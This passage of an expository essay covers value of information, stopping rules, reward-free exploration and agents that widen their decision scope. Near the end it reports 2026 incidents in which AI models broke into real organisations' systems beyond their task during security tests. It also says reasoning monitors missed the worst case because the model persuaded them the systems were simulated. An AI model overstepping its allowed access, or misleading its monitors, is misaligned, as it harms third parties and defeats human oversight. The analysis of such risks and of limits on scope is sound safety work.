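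People can also miss evidence they already have. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) argues that people ignore information that is irrelevant under their mistaken model. They still discover some errors, because the data they do consider relevant don't fit the model, but other errors can last indefinitely. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) studies a similar case in stopping problems, where an agent reduces its data to the few statistics it needs under its theory. The agent keeps the theory if some version of it can account for those statistics.

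The manager's count of passes and failures is a statistic of this kind. It leaves out their order, which the manager's model treats as irrelevant. Ten passes followed by ten failures would suggest that the machine had slipped, but they give the same count as ten of each mixed together, so a manager who kept only the count couldn't tell the difference.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make some observations that the rule wouldn't call for. With held-back sampling, the manager picks some shipped batches at random and tests one more part from each, taken from anywhere in the batch. After two passes, the model predicts that 14% of these parts will fail. If 30 out of 100 fail instead, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the manager should look for what the model has missed.

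Those 100 tests cost 800 at the usual price, but their total value under the model is about 15. A value-of-information calculation based on the model will therefore always count against testing, so the manager has to set the sampling rate some other way. Checking one batch in ten costs only 0.8 per shipped batch, but collecting 100 results then takes 1,000 batches. If the item being studied is irreplaceable and the test destroys it, the manager has no spares to sample.

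A model can also do well on average on held-back cases and still make an error that ruins the decision. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), agents use learned models to plan their actions. In a task that involved fetching a key, one model made only small prediction errors on every measure but never predicted that the agent would pick up the key, and the agent never reached its goal. With another model, whose large errors were confined to irrelevant details, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. Across a wider set of tests, models whose total errors were within 1% of each other differed in success rate by 60 percentage points. A useful check therefore has to cover the predictions the decision depends on, and the agent has to rely on its model to identify them.

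A second remedy is to check whether stopping is still right under a range of models. Suppose the manager knows only that between 30% and 60% of the parts in a bad batch would fail. After two passes, a third test could then be worth as much as 4.6, compared with 0.15 if the rate is known to be 60%. If the test costs 8, the manager should still stop under the one-step rule. If it costs 4, a manager who guards against the whole range would continue, and would waste nearly all of that money if the rate was in fact 60%. The remedy also protects only against models in the range, which leaves out half-good batches however wide the manager makes it.

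In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of too much caution. Their method chooses the experiment that would be most informative if an opponent could distort the model within a set limit. It then gives each result less weight than Bayes' rule would. At half weight, for example, the manager would need two passes to become as confident as one would normally make them, and so would destroy twice as many parts.

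Abdulsamad and colleagues tried different levels of distrust in the model in a simulated comparison of two product versions, where the results varied more than the model assumed. With full trust in the model, the typical error of the estimates was 0.106. It fell to 0.071 at a moderate level of distrust but rose to 0.120 at the highest level, which was worse than full trust. The experimenter has to choose the level before seeing the data.

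This kind of caution can also make an agent stop too early. As distrust grows, the calculated information gain from any experiment falls towards zero, so an agent that stops when the gain is small will stop sooner. To guard against this, the agent should instead use the highest value of the next observation under any plausible model, as in the example of the third test.

Neither remedy will add the supplier claim or the dealer to the manager's list. That requires someone else to review the list. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* suggests that newcomers are valuable in organisations because they may attend to things that the existing model treats as irrelevant.

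The batch example suggests what a review might be worth. At a cost of 8 per test, a manager who knew about the claim could test once more after a first failure and then claim or scrap, which would add 2.7 per batch to the one-step rule's earnings. Claiming immediately after the first failure would already add 2. Selling to the dealer would add at least 7.7 per batch, because the manager scraps 38.5% of batches and could sell each for 20. A review costing 500 would therefore pay for itself within 65 batches if it found the dealer, and within about 185 if it found the claim. The manager can't do this calculation beforehand, because it requires knowing what the review will find.

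Reviewers can also make the list worse. If they add a claim that the supplier would reject, the manager will pay 8 for a second test after each first failure and gain nothing from it. People may also keep using the current model after comparing it with a better one. Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* shows that a wrong model can persist against competitors that include the correct one, even when people see unlimited data. This can happen when the wrong model is simple and firmly held and the correct one is complicated.

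## Open-ended tasks with no final decision

The manager can tell when to stop testing because the tests inform a choice between shipping and scrapping. A researcher who studies how such machines wear out has no such choice to make, and neither does a robot that maps a building or an assistant that the factory keeps on for years. Something they learn today might matter next year in a decision nobody has thought of yet.

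Open-ended tasks lack both a final decision and a known payoff. The lack of a final decision is the smaller problem. Suppose the factory will make batches forever, and one test of the machine would raise the expected payoff of every later batch by 0.1. If the manager values each batch 1% less than the one before, the test is worth about 10, so it is worth buying for 8.

An example from Cohen and colleagues shows that an agent with a known payoff can also stop exploring in a task that never ends. At each step, the agent can take a safe action that earns 0.5, or a risky one that earns nothing until some unknown date and 1 per step after that. It starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the date will never come, and it values a reward one step later at 90% of the same reward now. Trying the risky action at the start raises its expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent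 tries again at step 100 and earns nothing, it should be 99% sure that the date will never come. Another attempt would lower its expected average to no more than 0.46, so it should take the safe action from then on.

Without a known payoff, the agent can't do this calculation at all.

### Exploring before the purpose is known

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an agent must explore when it doesn't yet know its purpose. The agent explores an environment with S states and A actions, in episodes of H steps that each start afresh. It sees where its actions lead but receives no reward. The agent is then given the rewards and must find, without exploring any further, a plan whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. It must do this for any rewards, even ones that an opponent has designed.

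Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes it needs is:

| | Episodes needed | If the number of states doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward known before exploring | SAH²/ε² | Doubles |
| Any reward possible afterwards | At least S²AH²/ε² | Quadruples |

With 1,000 states, not knowing the purpose therefore multiplies the exploration needed by about 1,000 in the worst case.

The difference comes from how much the agent has to know about each action. Suppose an action leads at random to one of 100 rooms. If the agent knows which rooms hold prizes, it needs only one number for that action, the chance of reaching a prize room. If someone may place the prizes later, the agent needs the chance of reaching each room. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound with an environment that has many such choice points. A later reward could make any of them the best place to go, so the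 agent has to learn about them all.

The method gives the agent a temporary, artificial reward for reaching each state in turn, so that it learns how to get there. The agent then follows a mixture of these routes, records where each action leads and estimates the probability of each outcome. It can ignore states that it would hardly ever reach whatever it did, because they can't add much to any reward.

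This exploration ends only when the agent knows enough about how the whole environment behaves to serve every possible purpose, which takes a number of episodes that depends on ε. In effect, the agent has a completeness objective with a margin of error.

Later work has reduced how fast the number of episodes needed grows with episode length, but not how fast it grows with the number of states. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improved on the original method with an algorithm that reduces the error for any plan under any reward. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, then proved that any method needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes if the effects of an action can change from step to step. No method can therefore avoid the S² factor in that setting, and an existing algorithm already comes within logarithmic factors of the bound.

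Shortening the list of possible purposes can reduce how much has to be learned. In reinforcement learning, each purpose is defined by a reward. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that preparing for a limited set of rewards takes less data than preparing for all of them, by a factor equal to the number of states in the environment. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier method that needs an amount of data that grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rewards. Going from 10 possible rewards to 1,000 would triple the data needed.

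The saving is guaranteed only when the agent must be very accurate. With 100 states, two actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants, the 2023 bound becomes linear in the number of states only for errors below about one in eight billion. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm raises this threshold to about one in a thousand.

The square can also disappear when the environment has a simple structure. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) covers environments in which a fixed set of features determines both the rewards and the effects of actions. This limits the possible purposes too, since every reward must be a weighted sum of those features.

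Many practical cases are closer to having a list of purposes than to having a completely unknown purpose. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that will have to perform dozens of tasks, a regulator who checks existing data against several safety criteria, and researchers who reanalyse a drug trial for outcomes that its designers had not specified. An engineer could list most of the robot's tasks before it starts exploring.

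### An agent that has to try everything

Jin and colleagues' agent starts each episode afresh, so nothing it does causes lasting damage. Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when an agent never restarts and can make mistakes it can't undo.

Under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in any environment a computer program could describe will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. This is true even though the guarantee is weak. "Optimal" here means doing as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap still qualifies if it does as well as it can there.

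The main step in the proof shows that the agent must try every course of action over and over. Suppose it tries one of them only five times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt, and then gives the highest possible reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the second one, it never gets that reward, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent therefore has to make the sixth attempt, and by the same argument the seventh, and so on without end.

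Suppose one of these actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The agent would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If the opportunity keeps returning and the agent keeps taking it, its chance of survival approaches zero.

The assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that the agent can't keep its reward close to the highest possible level forever in the true environment. If it could, it would have no reason to keep looking for something better.

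An agent is "incapacitated", in the technical sense, if after some point it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world could meet this definition only if it had lost much of its ability to act. The definition would also cover an agent whose operators had locked away everything dangerous, which a designer might welcome.

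The theorem applies to any event, not just the agent's destruction. If the event is the loss of an irreplaceable specimen, the agent will eventually destroy the specimen or lose the ability to. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so an agent that works for a limited time may do neither.

It also doesn't apply to every agent with an open-ended task. The agent with the safe and risky actions accepts that it may be missing something and stops exploring. The harm comes from requiring the agent to explore every possibility.

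Cohen and colleagues' alternative, called Mentee, never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, the chance that it hands over control falls towards zero. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, provided that rewards beyond some fixed horizon hardly count.

Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten maze where some tiles were traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents with the stronger guarantee, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

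Mentee's safety depends on the mentor's, and it can still fall into a trap while pursuing reward. It also decides when to ask for help based on how many bits of information it could gain. In the maze, it always asked when it could gain at least ten bits.

### Learning targets

Some environments contain more information than any agent could collect. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent shopping online. The agent would have to check every seller to be sure of getting the best deal, but it may find a good deal on the first page.

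*Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) proposes that such an agent should choose a learning target, which is the part of everything it could know about the environment that it tries to learn. A good target takes little information to learn and sacrifices little performance.

To find one, they use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing data. A compressed photograph takes up fewer bits than the original but loses some detail, and the theory gives the smallest number of bits that keeps the loss within a chosen limit. In Arumugam and Van Roy's version, the agent compresses the environment instead of a photograph, and the loss is the reward it misses by not knowing the rest. It looks for the target with the lowest

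bits needed to learn the target + β × expected squared shortfall in reward

where β sets how much performance matters compared with ease of learning.

The stallholder with the sunscreen and umbrellas shows how this works. Sun and rain are still equally likely, but the payoffs are now 1 for the right product, 0 for the wrong one and 0.8 for an even split. The stallholder can aim to learn the weather or settle for the split:

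| Target | Bits needed | Squared shortfall | Total if β is 10 | Total if β is 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock the right product | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stock both | 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |

If β is below 25, the stallholder should stock both and ignore the forecast. Above that, it pays to learn the weather.

The agent in *Deciding What to Learn* doesn't know in advance which targets are available, so it works out a new one before every action:

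1. It draws a sample of possible environments from its current beliefs.
2. It calculates how far each action would fall short of the best one in each of these environments.
3. It gives every action a probability in every environment, starting with equal ones. It then repeatedly raises the probabilities of actions that have a small shortfall there and are also common choices across the sample.
4. It picks one of the environments at random, takes an action according to the probabilities for that environment, and updates its beliefs with the result.

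The third step favours actions that are good enough in many environments, because the agent can choose them without finding out which environment it is in.

Arumugam and Van Roy tested the method on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. With β near zero, the agent chose almost at random. With a very large β, it behaved like Thompson sampling, a standard method that keeps looking for the best option. At intermediate values, it often settled on a good option sooner than it could have found the best one. It also found the best option faster than Thompson sampling did for some values of β. An agent that settles for "good enough" still ends up with the best option if the shortfall it tolerates is smaller than the gap between the best option and the next.

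Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, combined these targets with a method that chooses actions partly for the information they reveal. In tests with 50 options, adding easier targets improved slightly on that method alone in one type of problem and made no improvement in the other.

The designer sets β, and the theory doesn't determine its value. Arumugam and colleagues note that it has to be tuned for each problem. In both 2021 papers, the agent could also adjust β as it learned. This worked well, but the agent raises β as its uncertainty shrinks, so it still ends up looking for the best option.

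Learning targets define "enough" even when there is no final decision. But they measure information in bits, so a bit from an old inspection record counts the same as one from a test that destroys the part.

They also require a known reward, since otherwise the agent can't calculate a shortfall. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, come closer to dealing with an unknown purpose. Their agent learns a simplified model of its environment that has to give nearly the right answers for a chosen set of plans and a chosen set of ways to value the states. They prove that enlarging either set never reduces the number of bits needed. They also cite a result by Christopher Grimm and colleagues that only the true model gives exactly the right answers for every plan and every way of valuing the states.

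### Uses nobody foresaw

Defenders of basic research would object to setting any target in advance. In the 1960s, the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs. An enzyme from one of these bacteria later made it practical to copy DNA in large quantities, which laboratories now do for medical tests and forensic work. A calculation based on the decisions people could foresee at the time would have put almost no value on Brock's samples.

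Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that a fixed objective can prevent discovery. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to find their way out of a maze. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs solved the harder of two mazes, because the robots kept going down dead ends near the exit. When they instead selected robots that finished somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

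This is strong evidence against using closeness to a goal as a guide to what to try next. It is weaker evidence against having a goal, since Lehman and Stanley still used one to count the successful runs. Searching for novelty also worked because the maze was small and enclosed. When they opened the outer wall, the robots could find endless new places outside, and the search rarely reached the exit.

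Brock's example has a similar limit. People remember it because it succeeded, and a fair estimate of the value of undirected inquiry would have to include the studies that produced nothing useful. His samples were also cheap, and taking them left the springs unchanged. The argument for undirected inquiry is much weaker when each observation uses up something that can't be replaced.

### A probability distribution over future decisions

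A decision theorist could reply that unforeseen uses are just another kind of uncertainty. The agent can list the decisions that might come up, estimate how likely each one is, and add up

value of an observation = Σ (probability of the decision × value of the observation for that decision)

After two passes, for example, a third test is worth only 0.15 for the shipping decision. Suppose its results might also inform 100 later decisions, each with a 10% chance of coming up, and would be worth 1 in each one that does. Those decisions add an expected 10, which brings the test's value to 10.15, so the manager should run it at a cost of 8.

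This works well if the list is short and someone has reasons for the probabilities. But if the agent knows very little about its future decisions, it has to spread the probabilities over many possible ones, and the rule starts to work differently.

The batch shows how. The manager's break-even point of 2/3 comes from the payoffs. A toy maker deciding whether to use the parts might accept a lower probability, and an aircraft maker would want a much higher one. Suppose a future decision could have its break-even point anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, while the difference between using a good batch and using a bad one stays at 300. The value of a test for that decision is then

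150 × variance of the manager's belief after the test

which is above zero for any test that could change the belief at all. The next test would be worth:

| Results so far | For the shipping decision | For a decision with an unknown break-even point | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29 | 8.8 | 0.192 |
| One failure | 0 | 6.1 | 0.165 |
| One pass | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0.131 |
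| Two passes | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.074 |

The third column ranks the tests in the same order as information gain. The test after a failure, which was worthless when the manager could only ship or scrap, is now the second most valuable. If the manager gave extra weight to break-even points near 0 and 1, the values could get arbitrarily close to proportional to information gain. The manager would then choose tests the same way the knowledge-seeking agent does.

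Reward-free exploration behaves the same way. The amount of exploration needed can grow with only the logarithm of the number of possible purposes, so a list of a thousand is manageable. But if any combination of the S states might be the valuable one, there are 2^S possible purposes. The logarithm of that number is proportional to S, and the exploration needed is again proportional to S².

A broad distribution therefore removes one of the two reasons to stop, that no result could change the choice, and leaves only the cost of testing. After ten passes in a row, an eleventh test is worth about 0.000007 per future decision, so at a cost of 8 the manager would need to expect more than a million such decisions to justify it. An agent that expects its findings to serve very many people for a very long time could conclude that the test is justified, especially if it leaves out part of the cost.

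The loss from a destructive test includes the later evidence and choices that depended on what was destroyed. Quasi-option value only partly covers these. An agent that counts unforeseen uses for its data but not for the specimen will destroy specimens it should have kept.

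## Agents that widen the range of decisions they act on

An agent with an open-ended task has to guess how many decisions its findings will inform. Some agents can also increase that number, by taking on decisions nobody gave them or by offering their findings to more people. An agent's decision scope is the range of decisions it treats as its own to make or inform. An agent that can widen its scope can also delay its stopping point.

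### One finding, many decisions

After two passes, a third test is worth 0.15 to a manager with one batch to ship or scrap. Suppose instead that the machine made many identical batches in one run, so either all of them are good or all are bad. One result then informs the decision about every batch, so the test's value is multiplied by the number of batches. With 55 batches, the third test is worth slightly more than the 8 it costs.

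That is the answer under the one-step rule. Under full look-ahead, two batches are enough to justify a third test, because sharing the test lowers its cost to 4 per batch and it is already worth running at a cost of 5.

| Batches that depend on the result | Cost of a test per batch | One-step rule after two passes | Full look-ahead after two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | Stop | Stop |
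| 2 | 4 | Stop | Test again |
| 55 | 0.145 | Test again | Test again |

Whitmeyer proves more generally that repeating a decision never makes any information less valuable, even if the agent discounts later payoffs. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows that a change to a decision problem makes every observation at least as valuable as before, at every starting belief, exactly when it has the same effect as adding a separate decision and summing the two payoffs.

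The supplier claim from the manager's longer list of options fits this description. It raised the value of each test by the same amount as a separate decision about whether to repair the machine, where a repair would gain 50 if the batch was bad and lose 100 if it was good. The dealer's offer of 20 isn't equivalent to any separate decision, and it lowered the value of the first test. So, unlike an extra option, an extra decision can't make an observation less valuable as long as the payoffs add.

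The amount of testing grows only slowly as an agent makes more decisions that depend on the same unknown. Once the number of batches is large, each tenfold increase adds about four tests under full look-ahead, because a few more results make a mistake much less likely. Testing increases more when the new decisions depend on new unknowns, since each needs its own evidence.

Health economists have to choose a scope whenever they estimate the value of a clinical trial. They multiply the value per patient by the number of patients the decision will affect over a set period. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, calls this period the decision relevance horizon. Analysts have used horizons of 5 to 15 years. The horizon is a proxy for changes nobody can predict well, such as price cuts and new treatments.

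The choice of time horizon can greatly change the estimated value of a trial. *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss* estimated that a further trial could be worth at most £37–170 million. Cutting the horizon from ten years to two reduced this to £8–36 million. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, argue for modelling future changes explicitly when estimating who will benefit.

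Adding up values also takes care when the agent is risk-averse. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* considers two departments that report to headquarters what their information is worth. One chooses between nothing and an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The other chooses between a sure $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. At some levels of risk aversion, the first department's information brings the larger gain in expected utility, but the second department should pay more for its information. The conflict disappears if headquarters ranks options by expected payoff, as the manager does.

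### How the range grows

A manager who has promised to ship 50 of 100 identical batches can use a test result only for the other 50. The third test is then worth 7.3 instead of 14.6, so under the one-step rule it is no longer worth buying. If the manager got out of the promise, the test would be worth buying again, even though the batches had not changed. Merkhofer (1977), in *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility*, examined how the value of information depends on the decision maker's flexibility, and used the value of perfect information with full flexibility as an upper limit.

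Information can in turn justify a larger scope. Suppose the factory can buy untested batches from a single run at 45 each. One batch earns 34.6 on average after testing, so the manager should refuse it. But three batches can share the tests and earn more than 50 each, so the manager should buy three. Wilson (1975), in *Informational Economies of Scale*, found this effect in models of firms that buy technical information. In these models, better information and larger scale justify each other, so the best scale has no upper limit, even when production itself has no economies of scale.

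Learning can also reveal new decisions. While testing parts, the manager might notice that every failure came from the same mould, which raises the questions of whether to repair it and whether it spoiled other batches. Each question involves its own unknowns, and the evidence that settles it may raise more questions. When new options refine and replace only one old option, every observation is at least as valuable as before. If the agent keeps discovering new decisions, it can follow its stopping rule at every step and still never reach a point where nothing is worth learning.

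Whether this loop ends depends on how many new questions each answer brings. Suppose that settling one question raises, on average, m further questions that the agent considers worth settling. If m is below 1, the agent settles 1/(1 − m) questions on average, which is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. If m is above 1, the agent may never finish. Anything that makes the drawbacks of observing look smaller raises m, including a failure to count what the observation destroys.

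Some discoveries end the inquiry, such as a dealer's offer that beats every other option. The loop therefore continues only if the agent keeps finding options that make evidence more useful, and many tasks won't provide enough of them.

The agent can't fully plan for the loop. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 1995) distinguishes "Small World" uncertainty, about things the decision maker has already defined, from "Large World" uncertainty, about things nobody has thought to include. A clairvoyant who answers clear factual questions could tell a gambler how the next coin will land, but not that it might be better to bet on horses. A value-of-information calculation covers only Small World uncertainty. An agent in the loop may therefore expect to stop soon every time it does the calculation, so its forecasts would be a poor guide to how long it will continue.

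### Value of information as a test and as a reward

The manager uses value of information only to decide whether to test. The factory's reward is the payoff from the batches minus the cost of testing, so a high value of information doesn't increase it. If anything, a high value is a bad sign, because it means the manager could easily be about to make an expensive mistake.

Now suppose a consultant does the testing and earns a fee equal to the value of each test. Once no result could change the choice between shipping and scrapping, the manager is finished and the consultant would earn nothing from further tests. To earn more, the consultant needs the factory to face more decisions, or decisions with more at stake.

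These decisions don't have to be good for the factory. For example, a game might require the factory to guess whether the batch is good or bad, with a loss of 500 for a wrong guess and no prize for a right one. With no evidence, the factory should guess "good", for an expected loss of 150. Testing one part first reduces the expected loss to 95, so the test is worth 55. The manager would refuse to play because the factory can only lose or break even, but the consultant would agree to play because the game makes the test valuable.

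| Decision on offer | Average payoff after one test, before its cost | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ship or scrap a batch already known to be good | 100 | 0 |
| Ship or scrap the original batch | 39 | 29 |
| Play the guessing game | −95 | 55 |

The manager and the consultant rank the three decisions in opposite orders. A developer could accidentally give a research agent the consultant's motive, for instance by scoring it on how much its findings are worth to the people who use them. This would reward the agent for finding people with more to decide. The score looks sensible because, unlike a reward for information gain, it gives no credit for useless facts.

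The manager may still want a wider scope for ordinary reasons. An extra option can't lower the best expected payoff if having it costs nothing and changes nothing else, and the three batches at 45 each were worth buying. Testing for value of information therefore removes one motive for expansion but leaves the others. How far the manager expands depends on whether the payoff covers one batch or everything the manager can take on.

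### Incentives to observe and to control

Causal influence diagrams let designers look for such motives before building an agent. A diagram shows the agent's decision, its payoff and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat in order to get fit. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the program can't measure, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. They ask what the program would gain from observing, and what it would gain from controlling:

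| | Worth observing? | Worth controlling? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical activity | Yes | Yes | It affects both fitness and the best calorie intake |
| Step count | Yes | Yes | A more accurate count leads to better advice |
| Walking distance estimated from the step count | No | No | It adds nothing to the step count |
| Dirty gym clothes | Yes | No | They are evidence of exercise but don't make anyone fitter |
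| Skill of the tracker's designer, if the program knows the tracker's software | No | Yes | A better designer would have made a better tracker |

Something is worth observing if it could tell the agent something new about a payoff that its decision affects. Something can be worth controlling if a chain of arrows leads from it to the payoff, once the designer has removed the arrows from useless observations to the decision. But the agent may be unable to influence it, as with the tracker's designer. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, therefore add a stricter condition: an agent has an incentive to control something as a means to an end only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its payoff.

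Decision scope lies on such a chain for the consultant, whose actions affect how many decisions the factory faces, which in turn affects the fee. If the owner fixes a manager's list, no arrow runs from the manager's actions to the scope, so the chain is broken. But a manager who keeps the profit from any batch the factory can buy has the same chain as the consultant. The diagram doesn't distinguish these two, although only one of them would play the guessing game. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the method identifies which incentives are possible, not how strong they are.

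They also point out that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, which matters for the loop because every newly discovered decision changes the diagram. The designer can also leave out a route that the agent later finds.

Their remedy for an unwanted incentive is to stop the reward from depending on the thing the agent shouldn't influence. A program rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends may have reason to change its users' opinions, because that can make them easier to get clicks from. The designer can instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences, so that changing their opinions earns it nothing. Similarly, a designer could pay the consultant only for decisions that were on the list before the work began. The factory would lose some useful findings about other decisions, because the consultant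 would have no reason to look for them.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find secret information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to enter.

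Anthropic's earlier report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of these incidents, which the company then regarded as closer to operational failures. The later, harsher assessment found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. When researchers reran parts of that incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

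Researchers also built a test that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. They acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so the figures may not apply to real systems.

A missing connection setting can't explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access, and that model also took unauthorised actions.

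These incidents are evidence that agents will use options outside their assigned scope when those options help with the task, but not of the widening loop, in which an agent takes on further decisions because its findings have become more valuable. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The models kept looking for the same piece of information and entered more systems to get it. The incidents also don't show that any model calculated the value of information or received a reward for it.

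A value-of-information rule might not have stopped them either. They still lacked the secret, so more searching could have helped. The rule would also have ignored the harm to the other organisations unless someone had included it as a downside of searching.

### Limits on scope

The most direct limit is a set of decisions that someone else fixes and the agent can't change. The agent then misses every good option that nobody thought to include, such as the supplier claim or the dealer.

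Removing options can make testing more worthwhile. The first test, for example, is worth more without the dealer's offer. Whitmeyer discusses a 2005 result by Szalay in which an employer removes middling options to give an employee more reason to gather information, even though both want the same outcome. This works only if the employer knows what the employee believes and how the employee gathers information. To be sure that a shorter list lowers the value of information, the person setting the list should remove options that would be refining if added back.

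The limit also fails if the agent can reinterpret it. An instruction to consider "anything relevant to quality" would let the manager move from decisions about the batch to decisions about the mould and then the supplier. Even a precise list of options is incomplete if it doesn't state how many times the agent may count each decision, because a test that isn't worth running for one batch can be worth running for 55. The list therefore also needs a number of decisions and a time horizon.

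If each addition to the list of decisions needs approval, the agent can still act on useful discoveries. The supplier claim can go on the list once someone has checked that the supplier will pay. Review takes people's time and causes delay, which may be serious if the agent finds new options faster than people can assess them.

Reviewing additions one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose a reviewer lets the manager add identical batches one by one. Each raises the value of the third test by only 0.15, which looks harmless, but the 55th raises it enough to justify destroying another part. If the object is irreplaceable, the reviewer needs to ask which observations the whole enlarged set would justify, not how much the latest addition is worth.

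The agent may also influence the reviewer. If its reward rises with its scope, it can gain by exaggerating, because what it tells the reviewer affects the approval, and the approval affects the reward. An agent can mislead a reviewer even without any such plan. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read models' reasoning, on the records of the incidents. They missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the systems were simulated. Reviewers should therefore check the facts behind a request themselves, which makes each approval more work.

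A separate budget for irreversible observation works differently. It leaves the agent free to consider any decision but caps what it may use up, and no expected payoff can buy more. Suppose the manager may destroy at most two parts from each run:

| Batches that depend on the tests | Average payoff per batch with the cap | Average payoff per batch without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
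| 3 | 42.4 | More than 51 |
| Very many | Close to 47.1 | Close to 70 |

The cap has little downside when the agent's scope is small and much more when it is large. It is useful against a widening scope because the agent can't justify destroying more by taking on new decisions. But because the downside grows with the scope, the people in charge will be under most pressure to raise the cap exactly when it is working as intended. For a unique object, the cap has to be zero, which amounts to a ban on destroying it.

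An agent can exhaust its budget on poor tests, so it should still check that each test is worth running. Several agents with separate budgets can together destroy more than anyone intended, unless they share one budget. Someone also has to decide which observations count as irreversible before the agent makes them. Software can enforce the budget, just as it can take away an agent's search tools after a run of useless results. But it shouldn't rely on the agent to report the damage, because a model that had convinced itself that a real system was simulated would have reported none.
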